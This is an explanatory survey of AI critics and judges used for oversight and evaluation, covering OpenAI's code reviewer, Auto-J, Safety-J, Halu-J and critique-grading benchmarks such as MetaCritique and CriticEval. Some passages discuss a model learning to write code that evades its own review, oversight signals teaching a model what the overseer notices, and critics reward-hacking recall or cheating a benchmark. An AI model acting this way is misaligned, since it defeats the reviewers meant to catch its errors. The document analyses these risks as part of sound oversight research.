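By October 2025, the system was reviewing more than 100,000 outside pull requests (proposed code changes) a day. Inside OpenAI, it reviewed every pull request, and authors changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments. This is a more realistic measure than a contractor's rating, because the author understands the code and has to live with the result. But it doesn't measure correctness, because people can act on bad advice and ignore good advice. Trębacz (2025), in a talk also called *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describes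 dismissing comments on her own old code, then discovering after an hour's investigation that the reviewer had been right. Even experienced engineers whom OpenAI hired to judge comments on other people's code found it hard to tell which were correct.

The reviewer and the code writer are the same underlying model, as in the 2022 experiment, but the stakes are much higher. The model might learn to write code that gets past its own review. The team looked for signs of this by comparing the model's reviews of human-written and machine-written code. Authors made changes after 53% of the comments on human-written pull requests and 46% of those on pull requests written entirely by Codex. When the team cut the reviewer's computing budget, its performance also fell faster on Codex's code. Trębacz and colleagues conclude that the reviewer remains similarly effective on both, though they acknowledge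 that the two kinds of code differ. Their reading is reasonable, but both gaps are in the direction one would expect if the model were learning to get past its own review.

By 2026, a developer could make a general model review code by prompting it. OpenAI's *Build Code Review with the Codex SDK* explains how to do this with GPT-5.5. *Custom Code Review rules for Codex* (Srikanth, July 2026) describes how teams could add their own rules, such as keeping customer data out of logs.

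### What happened to the labelling plan

OpenAI wrote in June 2024 that it was "beginning the work" of putting critics like CriticGPT into its RLHF labelling. Its later posts on code review don't report whether it did this at scale, how the critics affected the labels, or whether the resulting models were better. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published the comparison that McAleese and colleagues called ideal.

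The later posts do describe critics in training, but without a human labeller. Trębacz and colleagues write that OpenAI relies on automated checks when it trains models to write code, and that these should catch as many mistakes as possible, even if they raise false alarms. They keep these checks separate from the reviewer that engineers see, partly because a model trained to satisfy a single verifier might learn habits that make later review less useful. They don't explain how the training checks work or how reliable the checks remain when a model is trained to satisfy them.

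In her talk, Trębacz mentions that engineers' responses to review comments could supply additional training signals. The role in OpenAI's undated job advertisement *Researcher, Alignment Oversight* includes developing techniques that feed oversight signals back into training while keeping the oversight reliable and independent. This is difficult because training on a signal also teaches the model what the overseer notices. OpenAI hasn't published a method for doing it.

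## Auto-J, an open judge for chat models

In October 2023, between OpenAI's two critic projects, GAIR released Auto-J, a judge with 13 billion parameters that anyone could download and run. It can compare two answers to a request, listing the factors that separate them before picking a winner or declaring a tie. It can also critique the shortcomings of a single answer and then rate it from 1 to 10. GAIR also released the training data, test data and grading criteria, so outsiders can trace in unusual detail how the judge was made.

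### What GAIR wanted from a judge

Li and colleagues set three requirements for the judge: generality, flexibility and interpretability. It should handle the wide range of things people ask of chat models, usually without a reference answer. It should both compare answers and rate them singly, since developers need comparisons to train a reward model and ratings to assess a finished system. It should also give reasons as well as numbers. In the paper's title, "alignment" has the fairly modest meaning of how well a model's answers suit people who want help with things like brainstorming or writing an email.

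Li and colleagues give two more reasons for not using GPT-4, neither of which applies to a downloaded judge. Paying for a commercial model gets expensive for anyone who often tests new models on a lot of data. The company behind it can also change the model at any time, which makes results hard to reproduce.

The paper's introduction cites Saunders and colleagues, OpenAI's 2022 critique team, in support of interpretability. Li and colleagues write that explanations make evaluation more reliable and make it easier for people to take part. This idea from oversight research plays a small role in the paper. Elsewhere, they call human judgment the best way to evaluate language models and object only that it is expensive, slow and laborious, which are reasons to want cheaper and faster evaluation more than scalable oversight.

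### How GAIR built Auto-J

The team sorted requests into 58 scenarios, such as planning, chitchat, code generation and writing a legal document. They wrote 332 criteria by hand, some general and some for particular scenarios. The criteria for planning, for instance, include feasibility, creativity, thoroughness and a clear layout.

The requests and answers came from public datasets in which people had compared two models' answers. Most were from Chatbot Arena, where users vote between models. GAIR trained a separate model to assign each request to a scenario. It was right about 73% of the time, so some requests presumably got the wrong criteria.

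Li and colleagues then gave GPT-4 the criteria and had it compare each pair of answers. They discarded every comparison in which GPT-4's verdict contradicted the human one. They capped each scenario at 100 pairs and ended up with 3,436 in total, though some scenarios had very few (code simplification had one).

*Self-Judge* (2024), which presents a rival judge, describes Auto-J as distilled from GPT-4. That is accurate for the explanations, but a human also supported every verdict in the pairwise data, whereas JudgeLM's training verdicts came from GPT-4 alone. GAIR's filter did not check the reasons, so an example stayed in even if GPT-4 picked the right answer for a bad reason.

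The filter probably also removed many ties. People labelled 27% of the test pairs as ties, but only 7% of the training pairs are ties. In another test, Li and colleagues found that GPT-4 rarely declares a tie. If it behaved the same way here, it would have disagreed with people on many tied pairs, and the filter would have left Auto-J with few examples for learning to recognise ties.

For the single-answer mode, GPT-4 wrote critiques and ratings of 960 answers. GPT-4 stuck too closely to the criteria when it was given them, so the team had it write one critique with the criteria and one without, then merge the two. One answer was a five-day itinerary for France that stopped after day four. Both critiques mentioned the missing day. The critique written without criteria added that travelling from Paris to the Riviera would use up much of day four, while the other criticized the lack of a budget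 and of less touristy attractions. The merged critique included all of these points and gave the plan 5 out of 10. The team couldn't use human preferences to filter these examples, because preferring one answer to another doesn't determine what rating either deserves.

GAIR trained Auto-J from LLaMA-2-13B-chat, an open model from Meta. To discourage it from favouring whichever answer came first, the team included each pair of answers in the training data twice, once in each order, and changed the verdict to match. Training used eight GPUs and took only 675 updates.

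### Why the judge doesn't see the criteria

GPT-4 wrote the training examples with the criteria in its prompt, but Auto-J receives only the request and the answers. In early experiments, GAIR also gave the judge the criteria, and the resulting models often just paraphrased them. If one criterion is that a plan should be feasible, a model can imitate GPT-4's critique by repeating "feasible" and adding a vague remark.

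Leaving the criteria out removes that shortcut. The judge has to learn from GPT-4's critiques that feasibility matters for plans and tone for emails. Li and colleagues compare this to context distillation, in which a model learns to follow instructions it no longer receives.

Auto-J is easy to use because users don't have to classify requests or write criteria. But it has no set place for users to state unusual standards, whereas Prometheus takes criteria as part of its input.

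### The 2023 test scores

Auto-J's scores are now of historical interest, since the models it was compared with are long out of date. The main test had 1,392 pairs of responses, 24 for each scenario. Each judge evaluated every pair in both orders and got credit only if its verdict matched the human one both times.

| Judge | Agreed with people | Same verdict in both orders | Agreed with people when its verdict was the same in both orders |
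|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 62.3% | 85.9% | 73% |
| Auto-J | 55.0% | 83.4% | 66% |
| LLaMA-2-70B-chat | 46.1% | 69.9% | 66% |
| ChatGPT | 42.7% | 62.4% | 68% |

The last column follows from dividing the first by the second.

These figures look low partly because the test is strict. A judge guessing at random among the three verdicts would score about 11%, because it would have to guess right twice. A judge that never declared a tie could score at most 73%. The 85% agreement between GPT-4 and people in the MT-Bench paper excludes ties. Ties are still a problem for newer judges. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) tested twelve general-purpose models as judges in seven languages and found that the models declared ties far less often than people did.

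The last column suggests that Auto-J's 12-point lead over ChatGPT came from its consistency. If we count only the verdicts each model kept when the answers were swapped, ChatGPT agreed with people slightly more often than Auto-J did. That doesn't make ChatGPT the better judge, because the pairs on which it was consistent were probably easier. But it does suggest that much of what Auto-J gained from training was resistance to the order of the answers, which was the purpose of the swapped examples.

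Li and colleagues write that Auto-J beat every model except GPT-4 in every group of scenarios, but their results show ChatGPT slightly ahead on exam questions, with 40.3% to Auto-J's 38.9%, a difference of one pair out of 72. GPT-4 scored 51.4%. Exam questions, where a judge most needs to know the right answer, were Auto-J's weakest group.

*Learning to Align Multi-Faceted Evaluation* (2025) retested Auto-J and scored each answer order separately, which is more lenient. Auto-J was right 79.7% of the time on GAIR's test pairs but only 27.8% on LLMBar, a harder set that tests whether judges prefer the answer that follows the instructions. It gave the same verdict in both orders on 84% of the LLMBar pairs, so most of its errors were the same in either order. JudgeLM failed similarly on adversarial pairs.

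### Critiques, ratings and rankings

Four graduate students compared Auto-J's critiques of 232 answers with those of other models. They preferred Auto-J's to GPT-4's in 107 cases, preferred GPT-4's in 84 and called the other 41 a tie. This lead is impressive for a small model compared with its teacher, but it came from two groups of scenarios, general communication and functional writing (such as job applications and recipes). In the rest, the students preferred GPT-4's critiques by 67 to 45, including by 17 to 8 on code and exam questions.

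GPT-4 also compared the critiques, and preferred Auto-J's to its own by 126 to 104. Li and colleagues suspect that Auto-J's clear structure led GPT-4 to give less weight to the content. *Reformatted Alignment* (2024), another GAIR paper, calls Auto-J the best critique model besides GPT-4, based on the MetaCritique rankings.

The ratings test used best-of-N selection. For each of 116 requests, two small chat models each wrote 32 answers, Auto-J picked the answer it rated highest from each model, and GPT-4 graded the choice out of 10. As the number of candidates rose from 8 to 32, the average grade rose from 8.21 to 8.34 for one chat model and from 7.49 to 7.97 for the other. With 32 candidates, Auto-J's choices scored higher than those of every other judge in the main comparison. The gains are small, and Auto-J was trained on output from GPT-4, the same model that graded its choices.

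Auto-J did best at ranking whole models. AlpacaEval is a leaderboard on which GPT-4 compares models' answers with those of an older OpenAI model. Li and colleagues had Auto-J rate the answers of 53 open models on the leaderboard and ranked the models by average rating. Their ranking had a rank correlation of 0.97 with GPT-4's, where 1 is a perfect match. On individual answers, the rank correlation between Auto-J's ratings and GPT-4's was only 0.55.

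Averaging over many answers explains much of the difference. The models' win rates also ranged from 22% to 96%, so putting most of them in roughly the right order wasn't very hard. Among models of similar quality, Auto-J moved some by as many as seven places. The 0.97 is useful to anyone running a leaderboard, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether to trust a particular answer.

### A judge without critiques does just as well

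Auto-J writes its reasons before its verdict, but this does not seem to help it decide. Li and colleagues trained another version on the same pairs to output only the verdict, and it agreed with people 55.0% of the time. Auto-J scored 54.8% in the conference version of the paper, whose figures differ slightly from the preprint's. The gap is about three pairs out of 1,392.

Li and colleagues conclude that Auto-J can write explanations for its judgments without losing accuracy. But the result also means that writing the explanations didn't make it noticeably more accurate.

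They also trained a scalar reward model on the same pairs, and it agreed with people 54.5% of the time. When each picked the best of 32 answers, the reward model did slightly better with one chat model (8.42 to 8.34) and Auto-J with the other (7.97 to 7.94). Auto-J's ratings correlated better with GPT-4's (0.57 against 0.39), but the comparison favored Auto-J because it had trained on 960 of GPT-4's ratings and the reward model had trained on none.

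Other teams' reward models also came close to Auto-J, even though they return only a number and Auto-J writes several paragraphs. On the leaderboard that Li and colleagues keep with their code, four of them score between 51.1% and 54.3%, against 55.0% for Auto-J. Reward models have no separate output for a tie, so the team counted two answers as tied when their scores were close enough, and chose the cutoff that gave each model its best result. This slightly inflates the reward models' results.

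Auto-J might still rely on its critiques when it writes them, and the verdict-only version might do equivalent work internally. One could test this by inserting a false complaint into a half-written critique and seeing whether the verdict changes. The experiment does show that this judge could reach the same accuracy on these pairs without writing a critique. That isn't very surprising for pairs of emails or recipes, where there is little to work out step by step.

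In one of the paper's examples, Auto-J reached the right verdict but gave some wrong reasons for it. A user wanted an email telling family about flights booked for Thanksgiving. Auto-J chose the second draft, as the human grader had, partly for the good reason that it asked about plans for meals and activities. But Auto-J also called the first draft "more formal and serious", though that draft's subject line began "Exciting News", and praised the second for including the arrival and departure dates, which were in both.

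Later experiments on whether explanations improve verdicts have had mixed results. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that judges generally became less consistent when told to skip the explanation. On hard comparisons, weaker models often became much less consistent, while a few of the strongest were unaffected or slightly more consistent. Mikhailov and colleagues measured agreement with people and found that asking for reasons raised it slightly when a judge assessed five qualities at once and lowered it slightly when the judge assessed them one at a time. The gain came mainly from three weak models, which also returned usable verdicts more often, while agreement fell for six of the other nine.

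*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) found that judges that gave the verdict before the critique had the best overall balance of accuracy, consistency and stability. Because these judges wrote the critique second, it couldn't have helped them reach the verdict.

### Explanations for the human reader

Li and colleagues, citing the 2022 OpenAI paper, say the critique is for the person reading it. This is a fair reason to provide one, since a critique can help a reader even if the judge reached its verdict in some other way.

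In the Auto-J paper, the graduate students said which critiques they preferred, but the paper doesn't test whether critiques help anyone. The students didn't grade answers with and without critiques, as OpenAI's contractors did, and nobody planted flaws for Auto-J to find. The students could therefore have preferred a well-organised critique even if it misled them.

In another of the paper's examples, Auto-J critiques a recipe for grilled salmon. It wrote that the main shortcoming was the absence of specific temperatures or cooking times, even though it went on to quote the recipe's cooking times. It also complained that the recipe didn't explain in detail how to tell when the fish is done, although the recipe says to cook it until it flakes easily with a fork. Li and colleagues present this critique as a success because it takes into account that the user may be a novice cook, but a novice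 who trusted it would think the recipe was worse than it is.

A fluent explanation is also poor evidence that a verdict is right. Mikhailov and colleagues showed people only the judges' explanations and asked which answer each one favoured. When the judge had been wrong, readers identified its wrong verdict from 87% of the explanations and the correct one from 2%, so most of the explanations were coherent arguments for the wrong verdict.

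### The bilingual version

In December 2023, GAIR released a version of Auto-J with 6 billion parameters that works in Chinese and English. Yuan Guo trained it on the original data and a Chinese translation by GPT-3.5. Its judgments matched people's on 53.5% of the English test pairs and 49.4% of the Chinese ones. The Chinese pairs were also machine translations, so the second figure doesn't measure how well the judge matches the preferences of Chinese users. According to the repository, the model sometimes inserts English words into Chinese critiques and is weak at arithmetic and code.

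GAIR also released a compressed version of the original Auto-J that needs about 8 gigabytes of graphics memory, so it can run on an ordinary gaming computer. Both releases fit the aim of making evaluation cheap and widely available.

### Safety-J

GAIR's next judges were more specialised. *SAFETY-J* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a 7-billion-parameter judge that labels a chat model's answer safe or unsafe, in English or Chinese, and explains why. Some of the team worked at Huawei.

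Safety-J relied less on GPT-4 than Auto-J did. Three human experts annotated or checked the safety labels on 19,030 examples and settled disagreements by majority vote. Two open models, Llama 3 and Qwen, then received the correct labels and wrote critiques to justify them. Safety-J learned from these critiques.

Safety-J gives its verdict before its critique, unlike Auto-J. Liu and colleagues found that putting the critique first lowered accuracy on all five of their test sets, by 0.2 to 6.2 points. Removing critiques from the training data also lowered accuracy on all five, by 0.4 to 3.7 points.

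The second result appears to conflict with Auto-J's, where the critiques made no difference, but the order in which the judges write might explain this. Safety-J writes its critiques after its verdicts, so they must help during training, perhaps by teaching the model which features of an answer matter. Auto-J may have had the same benefit and lost it by writing the critique first. This is only a guess, because the two judges differ in many other ways.

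Liu and colleagues then improved the critiques without asking people to grade each one.

1. They trained two versions of the judge on different sets of critiques.
2. Both versions wrote new critiques of the training examples.
3. Qwen scored each version on a separate validation set, by splitting its critiques into single statements and checking how many were true and how many of a human expert's points they covered.
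4. The better version trained further, with its own critiques as examples to prefer and the other version's as examples to avoid.
5. The team repeated the process with the two best versions so far, until they had five.

Step 4 uses direct preference optimization (DPO), a training method that makes preferred outputs more likely than rejected ones without a separate reward model. Accuracy barely changed on three of the test sets and rose gradually on the two harder ones.

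Safety-J averaged 84.1% across the five test sets, compared with 77.6% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 78.8% for the larger version of ShieldLM, a similar safety judge. Its lead over ShieldLM shrinks from about five points to three without the test set that Liu and colleagues built themselves. Auto-J's critiques did poorly on the same team's tests, especially in Chinese, but GAIR had trained the original Auto-J on English data and for general helpfulness.

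The team also tried using Safety-J's critiques to correct answers. Human experts judged 42 of Qwen-14B-Chat's answers to 100 difficult requests safe. After Qwen revised its answers using the critiques, 78 were safe, compared with 51 when it used ShieldLM's. Safety-J improved the output of a model twice its size, which is closer to oversight than anything in the Auto-J paper. But the team didn't report what happened when Qwen tried again without a critique, and people could still tell which answers were safe.

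Safety-J can also take a custom rule in its prompt. On 100 examples written around specific rules, its accuracy rose from 59% to 88% when the prompt included the relevant rule. This is a notable change from Auto-J, where GAIR left the criteria out of the input because the model repeated them. However, a single rule is much easier to apply than a long list.

### Halu-J

Wang, Chern and colleagues (2024) built Halu-J, a 7-billion-parameter judge for hallucinations, the false or unsupported statements that language models produce. Halu-J receives a claim and several pieces of evidence. It sorts the evidence into irrelevant, partly relevant and highly relevant, arranges it in that order, analyses each piece, and then decides whether the claim is true, false or neutral.

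In one example, Halu-J had to judge the claim that the Aegean Sea is far from the Black Sea. It set aside passages about an actress and a film director, noted that several others covered only the Aegean's history and culture, and relied on one passage that describes how the two seas connect. It correctly called the claim false. Mistral-7B, which GAIR trained further to make Halu-J, wrote that the seas are "geographically close" but then called the claim true.

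The team made the training and test data from FEVER, an existing set of claims with one piece of evidence each. GPT-4-Turbo wrote extra passages to distract or mislead the judge, then wrote model critiques after being given the correct label. A final round of DPO trained Halu-J to prefer its own responses with correct labels over those with incorrect ones, which raised accuracy only from 90% to 91%.

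On claims with several pieces of evidence, Halu-J scored 91%, compared with 83% for GPT-4o and 78% for the original Mistral. This test favoured Halu-J, because the same process had produced its training data. On claims with one piece of evidence, Halu-J narrowly beat GPT-4o on FEVER but trailed it on the other four test sets, including HaluEval, where it scored 65% to GPT-4o's 81%.

GPT-4-Turbo rated Halu-J's critiques 83.9 out of 100, slightly below the 85.9 it gave GPT-4o's. On a sample of 100, GPT-4-Turbo's ratings had a correlation of 0.70 with the researchers' own.

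Halu-J put 68% of the evidence in the right category, more than any other model tested. Mistral sorted only 51% correctly but still labelled 78% of claims correctly, and Wang and colleagues conclude that a model may not need to sort evidence well to reach the right verdict. This result, like Auto-J's verdict-only version, is a reason not to treat a correct label as proof of sound analysis. They also urge users to double-check Halu-J's results when the stakes are high. The critique makes this easier than usual because it identifies which piece of evidence the verdict depends on.

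## How to tell a good critique from a bad one

Even when someone knows which answer is better, a critique is harder to grade than a verdict because it has no single correct version. Two careful reviewers of the same legal memo will write different critiques, and both may be right. But a team training a critic has to decide which critiques to reward, and anyone who relies on the critic needs to know how often it misleads.

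In 2024, GAIR published MetaCritique, a method that breaks a critique into single statements. It then counts how many of the statements are true, and how many of the points the critique should make are covered. Safety-J scored its judge's critiques in much the same way.

### How MetaCritique works

Sun and colleagues start with a question, a model's answer and a critique of that answer. GPT-4 does the rest in three steps.

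1. GPT-4 writes its own answer to the question and its own critique of the model's answer. These become the reference answer and the reference critique.
2. GPT-4 splits both critiques into atomic information units (AIUs), the smallest statements that make sense alone. "Flour isn't sweet, so the right answer is powdered sugar" would become two units.
3. GPT-4 labels each unit true or false, writing out its reasoning first. To measure precision, it checks each statement in the critique against the question, the model's answer and the reference answer. To measure recall, it goes through the reference critique and checks whether the critique under test states or implies each point.

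Suppose a critique makes five statements and four are true. Its precision is 4/5, or 0.80. If the reference critique makes eight points and the critique covers four of them, its recall is 4/8, or 0.50. MetaCritique combines the two as an F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.80 × 0.50 / 1.30 ≈ 0.62.

F1 is never higher than the ordinary average of precision and recall (0.65 here), and it falls towards the lower of the two as they move apart. A critic therefore can't score well by making only one safe remark or by making every possible complaint.

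The precision check's instructions to GPT-4 state that the reference answer may contain flaws. The recall check has no such safeguard, because it treats the reference critique as a complete list of what a good critic would mention.

### How well GPT-4 does the marking

Sun and colleagues tested the method on 100 questions from 16 public datasets, each paired with a flawed model answer. The tasks were question answering, reasoning, summarization and entailment (deciding whether one statement follows from another). The team left out tasks such as coding, where finding the mistake may require tools. Each answer had one critique by a person and two by language models, 300 in all. Two graduate students labelled every unit, and a third reviewed their work.

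GPT-4 matched the students' labels on 85% to 89% of units, depending on the task and on who had written the critique. Another student labeled a random sample of 100 units and matched the original labels on 85% to 90%. When GPT-4 had to work out the answer and judge the statement in one step, instead of writing the reference answer first, its accuracy in judging whether model-written critiques were true fell from 88% to 81%.

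The team then calculated a "gold" F1 score for each critique from the students' labels. MetaCritique's scores had a correlation of 0.84 with the gold scores for human-written critiques and 0.89 for model-written ones. When GPT-4 simply rated each critique from 1 to 7, the correlations were 0.51 and 0.39.

These figures are less impressive than they look, because the students labelled units that GPT-4 had extracted, using references that GPT-4 had written. If a reference left out a serious error, the gold score didn't account for it. The correlations therefore test whether GPT-4 can label statements as people do, not whether F1 is a good measure of a critique. They also disadvantage the direct rating, since the gold scores come from MetaCritique's own formula.

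Two other results partly fill the gap. Students rated GPT-4's reference answers and critiques at about 6.5 out of 7, so most of the references were probably good. Sun and colleagues also had GPT-4 revise answers using each of two competing critiques. Both GPT-4 and people tended to prefer the revision based on the critique with the higher F1. The second result is better evidence, because a person can compare two revisions without seeing the references.

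### Why Auto-J outscored people

The team used MetaCritique to rank several critics, including GAIR's own Auto-J and two other open models, UltraCM and SelFee.

| Critic | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-J | 76.4 | 70.7 | 71.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 80.8 | 64.3 | 68.7 |
| UltraCM | 73.6 | 66.8 | 67.8 |
| People | 83.2 | 60.7 | 64.0 |
| SelFee | 69.6 | 51.1 | 54.2 |

People made the fewest false statements but came fourth because their recall was low. In the test data, human critiques averaged 3.3 units and GPT-4's reference critiques averaged 7.0. A critique of three short sentences will rarely cover seven points, even if it covers the three that matter.

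The averaging method also puts human critiques at a disadvantage. The F1 column is the mean of the scores for individual critiques, and a critique that matches no point in the reference gets zero, however accurate it is. Calculating F1 from the average precision and recall instead would give human critiques 70.2 and Auto-J 73.4, shrinking the gap from seven points to three.

Auto-J may also have had an advantage because it learned to write critiques from GPT-4's examples and GPT-4 wrote the references, so the two may tend to mention the same things. The ranking is reasonable evidence that Auto-J's critiques cover more of what GPT-4 would include than human-written critiques do, but weak evidence that they are more useful.

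### Two hard cases

MetaCritique's test data contains no code, but the earlier median function, which is wrong for lists of even length, makes the arithmetic easy to follow.

Suppose GPT-4's reference critique misses this bug and makes four minor points about variable names, comments, type hints and empty lists. We test the good critique quoted earlier, which names the bug and gives an example of it. Both statements are true, so its precision should be 1. But it covers none of the four reference points, so its recall is 0, which makes its F1 0. If GPT-4's reference answer contains the same bug, GPT-4 may also mark both statements false.

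The best critique anyone could write of this function would get the lowest possible score. That might be tolerable for a leaderboard if it happened rarely, but it is a serious problem for scalable oversight, where critics are meant to notice what others miss.

Now suppose the reference critique does include the bug, along with seven trivial points. One critic lists six of the trivial points and leaves out the bug, so its recall is 6/8. Another names only the bug, so its recall is 1/8. Both have a precision of 1, which gives them F1 scores of 0.86 and 0.22. The useless critique scores almost four times as high because every unit has the same weight.

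A better reference critique would fix the second case. If it contained only the bug, the six trivial points would score 0 and the critic that named the bug would score 1. The same fix would work for the first case only if someone already knew about the flaw.

An example in the paper's appendix has a similar problem. In the question, Kevin is more physically versatile than Nick because one of them is an injured athlete in bed, and the task is to identify which one. A model answered Kevin, which is wrong. The open model Vicuna-33B then wrote a critique that wrongly called the answer correct and faulted only the explanation. MetaCritique still marked five of the critique's seven statements true, including the observation that Nick is injured. Combined with a recall of 2/5, this gives an F1 of 20/39, or 0.51 (the paper prints 10/39, apparently by mistake).

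### Shorter references, written by people

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese company Alibaba, tries to deal with trivial criticisms. It studies models that compare two answers, criticise both and pick the better one. In one example, a model correctly prefers one account of the French Revolution to another, but says that both are factually correct and praises the winner's structure. A human reviewer had preferred the same account because the other contained historical errors.

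The team labelled 49 model-written critiques by hand as sound or flawed, then tested several automatic ways of predicting the labels. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro got 36 right when it judged the critiques with no reference, and 42 using an F1 score against every point in a human critique of the same answers. It got 45 right when it first set aside the nitpicks and compared only the core points. The difference between 42 and 45 is too small to mean much, but having a human critique to compare with clearly helped. For the cheaper GPT-5 mini, the three figures were 24, 38 and 42.

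With Gemini, recall against all the human points did slightly better still, at 46 out of 49. Wang and colleagues nevertheless chose F1 for training because they found rewarding recall tends to cause reward hacking. A critic can presumably raise its recall just by listing more points.

Researchers who used human critiques as the standard found that 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts came with flawed critiques, compared with 34% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a small open model trained to judge. A test that checks only verdicts would miss these flawed critiques.

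*EnGRICH* (2026) describes a similar measure. GPT-5.5 turns human feedback on a pair of answers into a checklist of three to seven items, extracts the claims from a model's critique, and matches claims to items one to one. The score is

F1 = 2M / (a + h),

where M is the total strength of the matches, a is the number of claims and h is the number of checklist items. A critique with five claims that fully matches three of four items scores 6/9, or 0.67. Matching one to one also stops a critic from using a single vague complaint to get credit for several items.

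This resembles MetaCritique's formula, except that a statement counts towards precision only if a person made the same point, rather than whenever it is true. A true and important observation that the person missed therefore lowers the score. The human checklist helps with the six trifles if the people who wrote the feedback concentrated on what mattered, but it makes the first hard case slightly worse.

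### Marking the verdict or the correction

Evaluators can avoid depending on a reference critique by planting a flaw and checking whether the critique finds it. OpenAI did this when it asked people to rate whether CriticGPT had found a known bug. Evaluators can also ignore the critique's text and grade only its verdict.

*CriticBench* (Lin, Gou and colleagues, 2024) takes the second approach. The team, mainly at Tsinghua University in Beijing, collected about 3,800 model-written answers to problems in mathematics, common sense, code and other kinds of reasoning. A critic analyses each answer and says whether it is right. *CriticBench* checks that verdict against the answer's label, which the team assigned using matching rules and GPT-4, with a manual review where those two disagreed.

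CriticBench also reports precision, recall and F1, but it counts answers instead of statements. Precision is the share of the critic's "wrong" verdicts that were correct, and recall is the share of wrong answers the critic caught. The scores can depend heavily on the prompt. Vicuna-13B called 22% of the answers wrong with one prompt and 5% with another, although 52% were wrong. Lin and colleagues also found that weaker models could sometimes assess a stronger model's answers better than the stronger model assessed its own.

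A label is a firm standard for checking a critic's verdict, but it can't be used to check the critic's reasons. In *RealCritic*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked graduate students to read critiques written for CriticBench's mathematics problems. In 26% of cases, the verdict was right but the critique was poor. For instance, the critic might correctly call a solution wrong but blame the wrong step. These poor critiques made up 32% of those with correct verdicts, close to what Wang and colleagues found for Gemini and Claude on a different task.

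The students also rated 15% of the critiques as good even though the verdict was wrong, but this figure means little because, under the team's instructions, a critique with a wrong verdict counted as poor only if it contradicted itself.

Tang and colleagues, at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, and Alibaba, propose judging a critique by the correction it leads to. In their benchmark, the critic reads a solution, criticises it and writes a corrected version, which is scored only on whether its final answer matches the answer key. About half of the 2,093 original solutions are right, so a critic that changes nothing scores about 50%. When correcting other models' work, OpenAI's o1-mini scored 65.6% and GPT-4o scored 55.1%. When criticising their own work, o1-mini gained about three points, while the other five models lost between two and five because they rarely fixed their wrong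 answers and often changed right ones to wrong ones.

This method handles both hard cases well. A critic gets credit for finding a fatal flaw whether or not anyone else noticed it, and gets none for listing six trivial flaws if the answer stays wrong.

A model could cheat by ignoring the solution it was given and solving the problem from scratch. The team told models to keep the original steps up to the first error, and 98 of 100 sampled outputs followed the required format. The scores are more reassuring, because both GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B would have done better by cheating. GPT-4o solved 58.6% of the problems on its own but only 55.1% after criticising someone else's solution. For Qwen2.5-72B, the figures were 64.0% and 57.2%.

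Even without cheating, the score mixes the ability to critique with the ability to solve problems. A strong solver can write a vague critique and still fix the answer, while a model that writes a precise critique gets no credit if it then makes an arithmetic mistake. The precise critique would be much more useful to a person who needs help checking the answer. The method also needs an answer key, so it can't be used for most of the work that people find hard to check.

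### References that people revise

The abstract of *CriticEval* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) opens by naming two uses for critics, scalable oversight and models that improve themselves. The team, at the Beijing Institute of Technology and Shanghai AI Laboratory, covered nine tasks, including translation, summaries, mathematics and code. For each answer, GPT-4 drafted a critique and human experts revised it. The revised critique is treated as correct and serves as the reference. GPT-4 then rates other critiques from 1 to 10, on a scale where the reference scores 8.

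The references made GPT-4's ratings of critiques much more reliable. Their correlation with people's ratings was 0.66 with a reference and 0.47 without one. The average for people was 0.79. This is a fairer test than MetaCritique's gold scores because people rated the critiques directly instead of through a formula. Human annotators also sorted the failures in model-written critiques. The most common were missed errors and missing or weak suggestions, which supports the emphasis on recall.

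A single overall rating at least lets GPT-4 give more weight to a serious error than to six trivial ones, though nobody can check exactly how it weighed them. The scale also leaves room above 8 for a critique that is better than the reference, but to award a 9, GPT-4 would have to identify a point missing from the reference as both true and important. GPT-4's own critiques of single answers averaged 7.8, which isn't surprising because it also drafted the references.

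Lan and colleagues also tested whether better critiques lead to better corrections, using the same model to make all the corrections. InternLM2-20B fixed 10% of the flawed answers in mathematics and code with its own critiques and 50% with the human-revised ones. Separating the critic from the corrector removes the main confusion in RealCritic's scores. But GPT-4 had seen the correct answers when it drafted the critiques that humans then revised, so some of them may have revealed the answer.

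### Models that debate the verdict

GAIR has also tried to replace most of the human marking. *Can Large Language Models be Trusted for Evaluation?* (Chern, Chern and colleagues, 2024) describes ScaleEval, which tests judges that compare two answers. It doesn't test critiques. GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo each pick the better answer and give reasons, then read one another's reasons and keep or change their verdicts. If they still disagree after the last round, a person reads the arguments and decides. The final verdict is treated as the correct answer when testing other judges.

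The debates matched human experts on 60% to 87% of comparisons, depending on the task and the pair of models. GPT-4 Turbo alone matched them on 53% to 77%, and the debates did better in 11 of 12 settings. Each setting had only 30 comparisons, but the pattern is fairly consistent.

A person steps in only when the models disagree, so an error that all three share ends up in the answer key. The test is also partly circular, because GPT-4 Turbo, the best judge at 78% agreement with the debates, had been one of the three debaters. And agreement doesn't prove that a judge applied the right standard. On mathematics, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the debates 65% of the time whether it had proper criteria for good reasoning or gibberish in their place.

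Chern and colleagues call their method "scalable" in the cheaper-evaluation sense, because nobody can afford to collect expert labels for every new task.

### One judge, four standards

Auto-J and GPT-3.5 both appear in four of these tests, so it's possible to see how much the choice of test matters.

| Test | What stands in for the truth | Auto-J | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaCritique (F1) | GPT-4's answer and critique | 71.1 | 68.7 |
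| CriticBench (F1) | Whether the answer is right | 65.3 | 51.4 to 69.9, depending on the prompt |
| CriticEval (out of 10) | A critique revised by people | 4.2 | 5.2 |
| ScaleEval (agreement) | Debating models, or a person | 61.9% | 62.9% |

Whether Auto-J writes better critiques than GPT-3.5 depends on which test one trusts. Auto-J does better on MetaCritique, where GPT-4 wrote the reference critiques, but clearly worse on CriticEval, where people revised them. The references may not be the only reason, since CriticEval also includes translation, mathematics and code, which are hard for a small model and absent from MetaCritique's data.

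### When there is no reference to trust

Sun and colleagues say that recall doesn't suit creative tasks. A story can be good in many ways, and reviewers can make many different useful suggestions, so nobody can list every point a critique should make.

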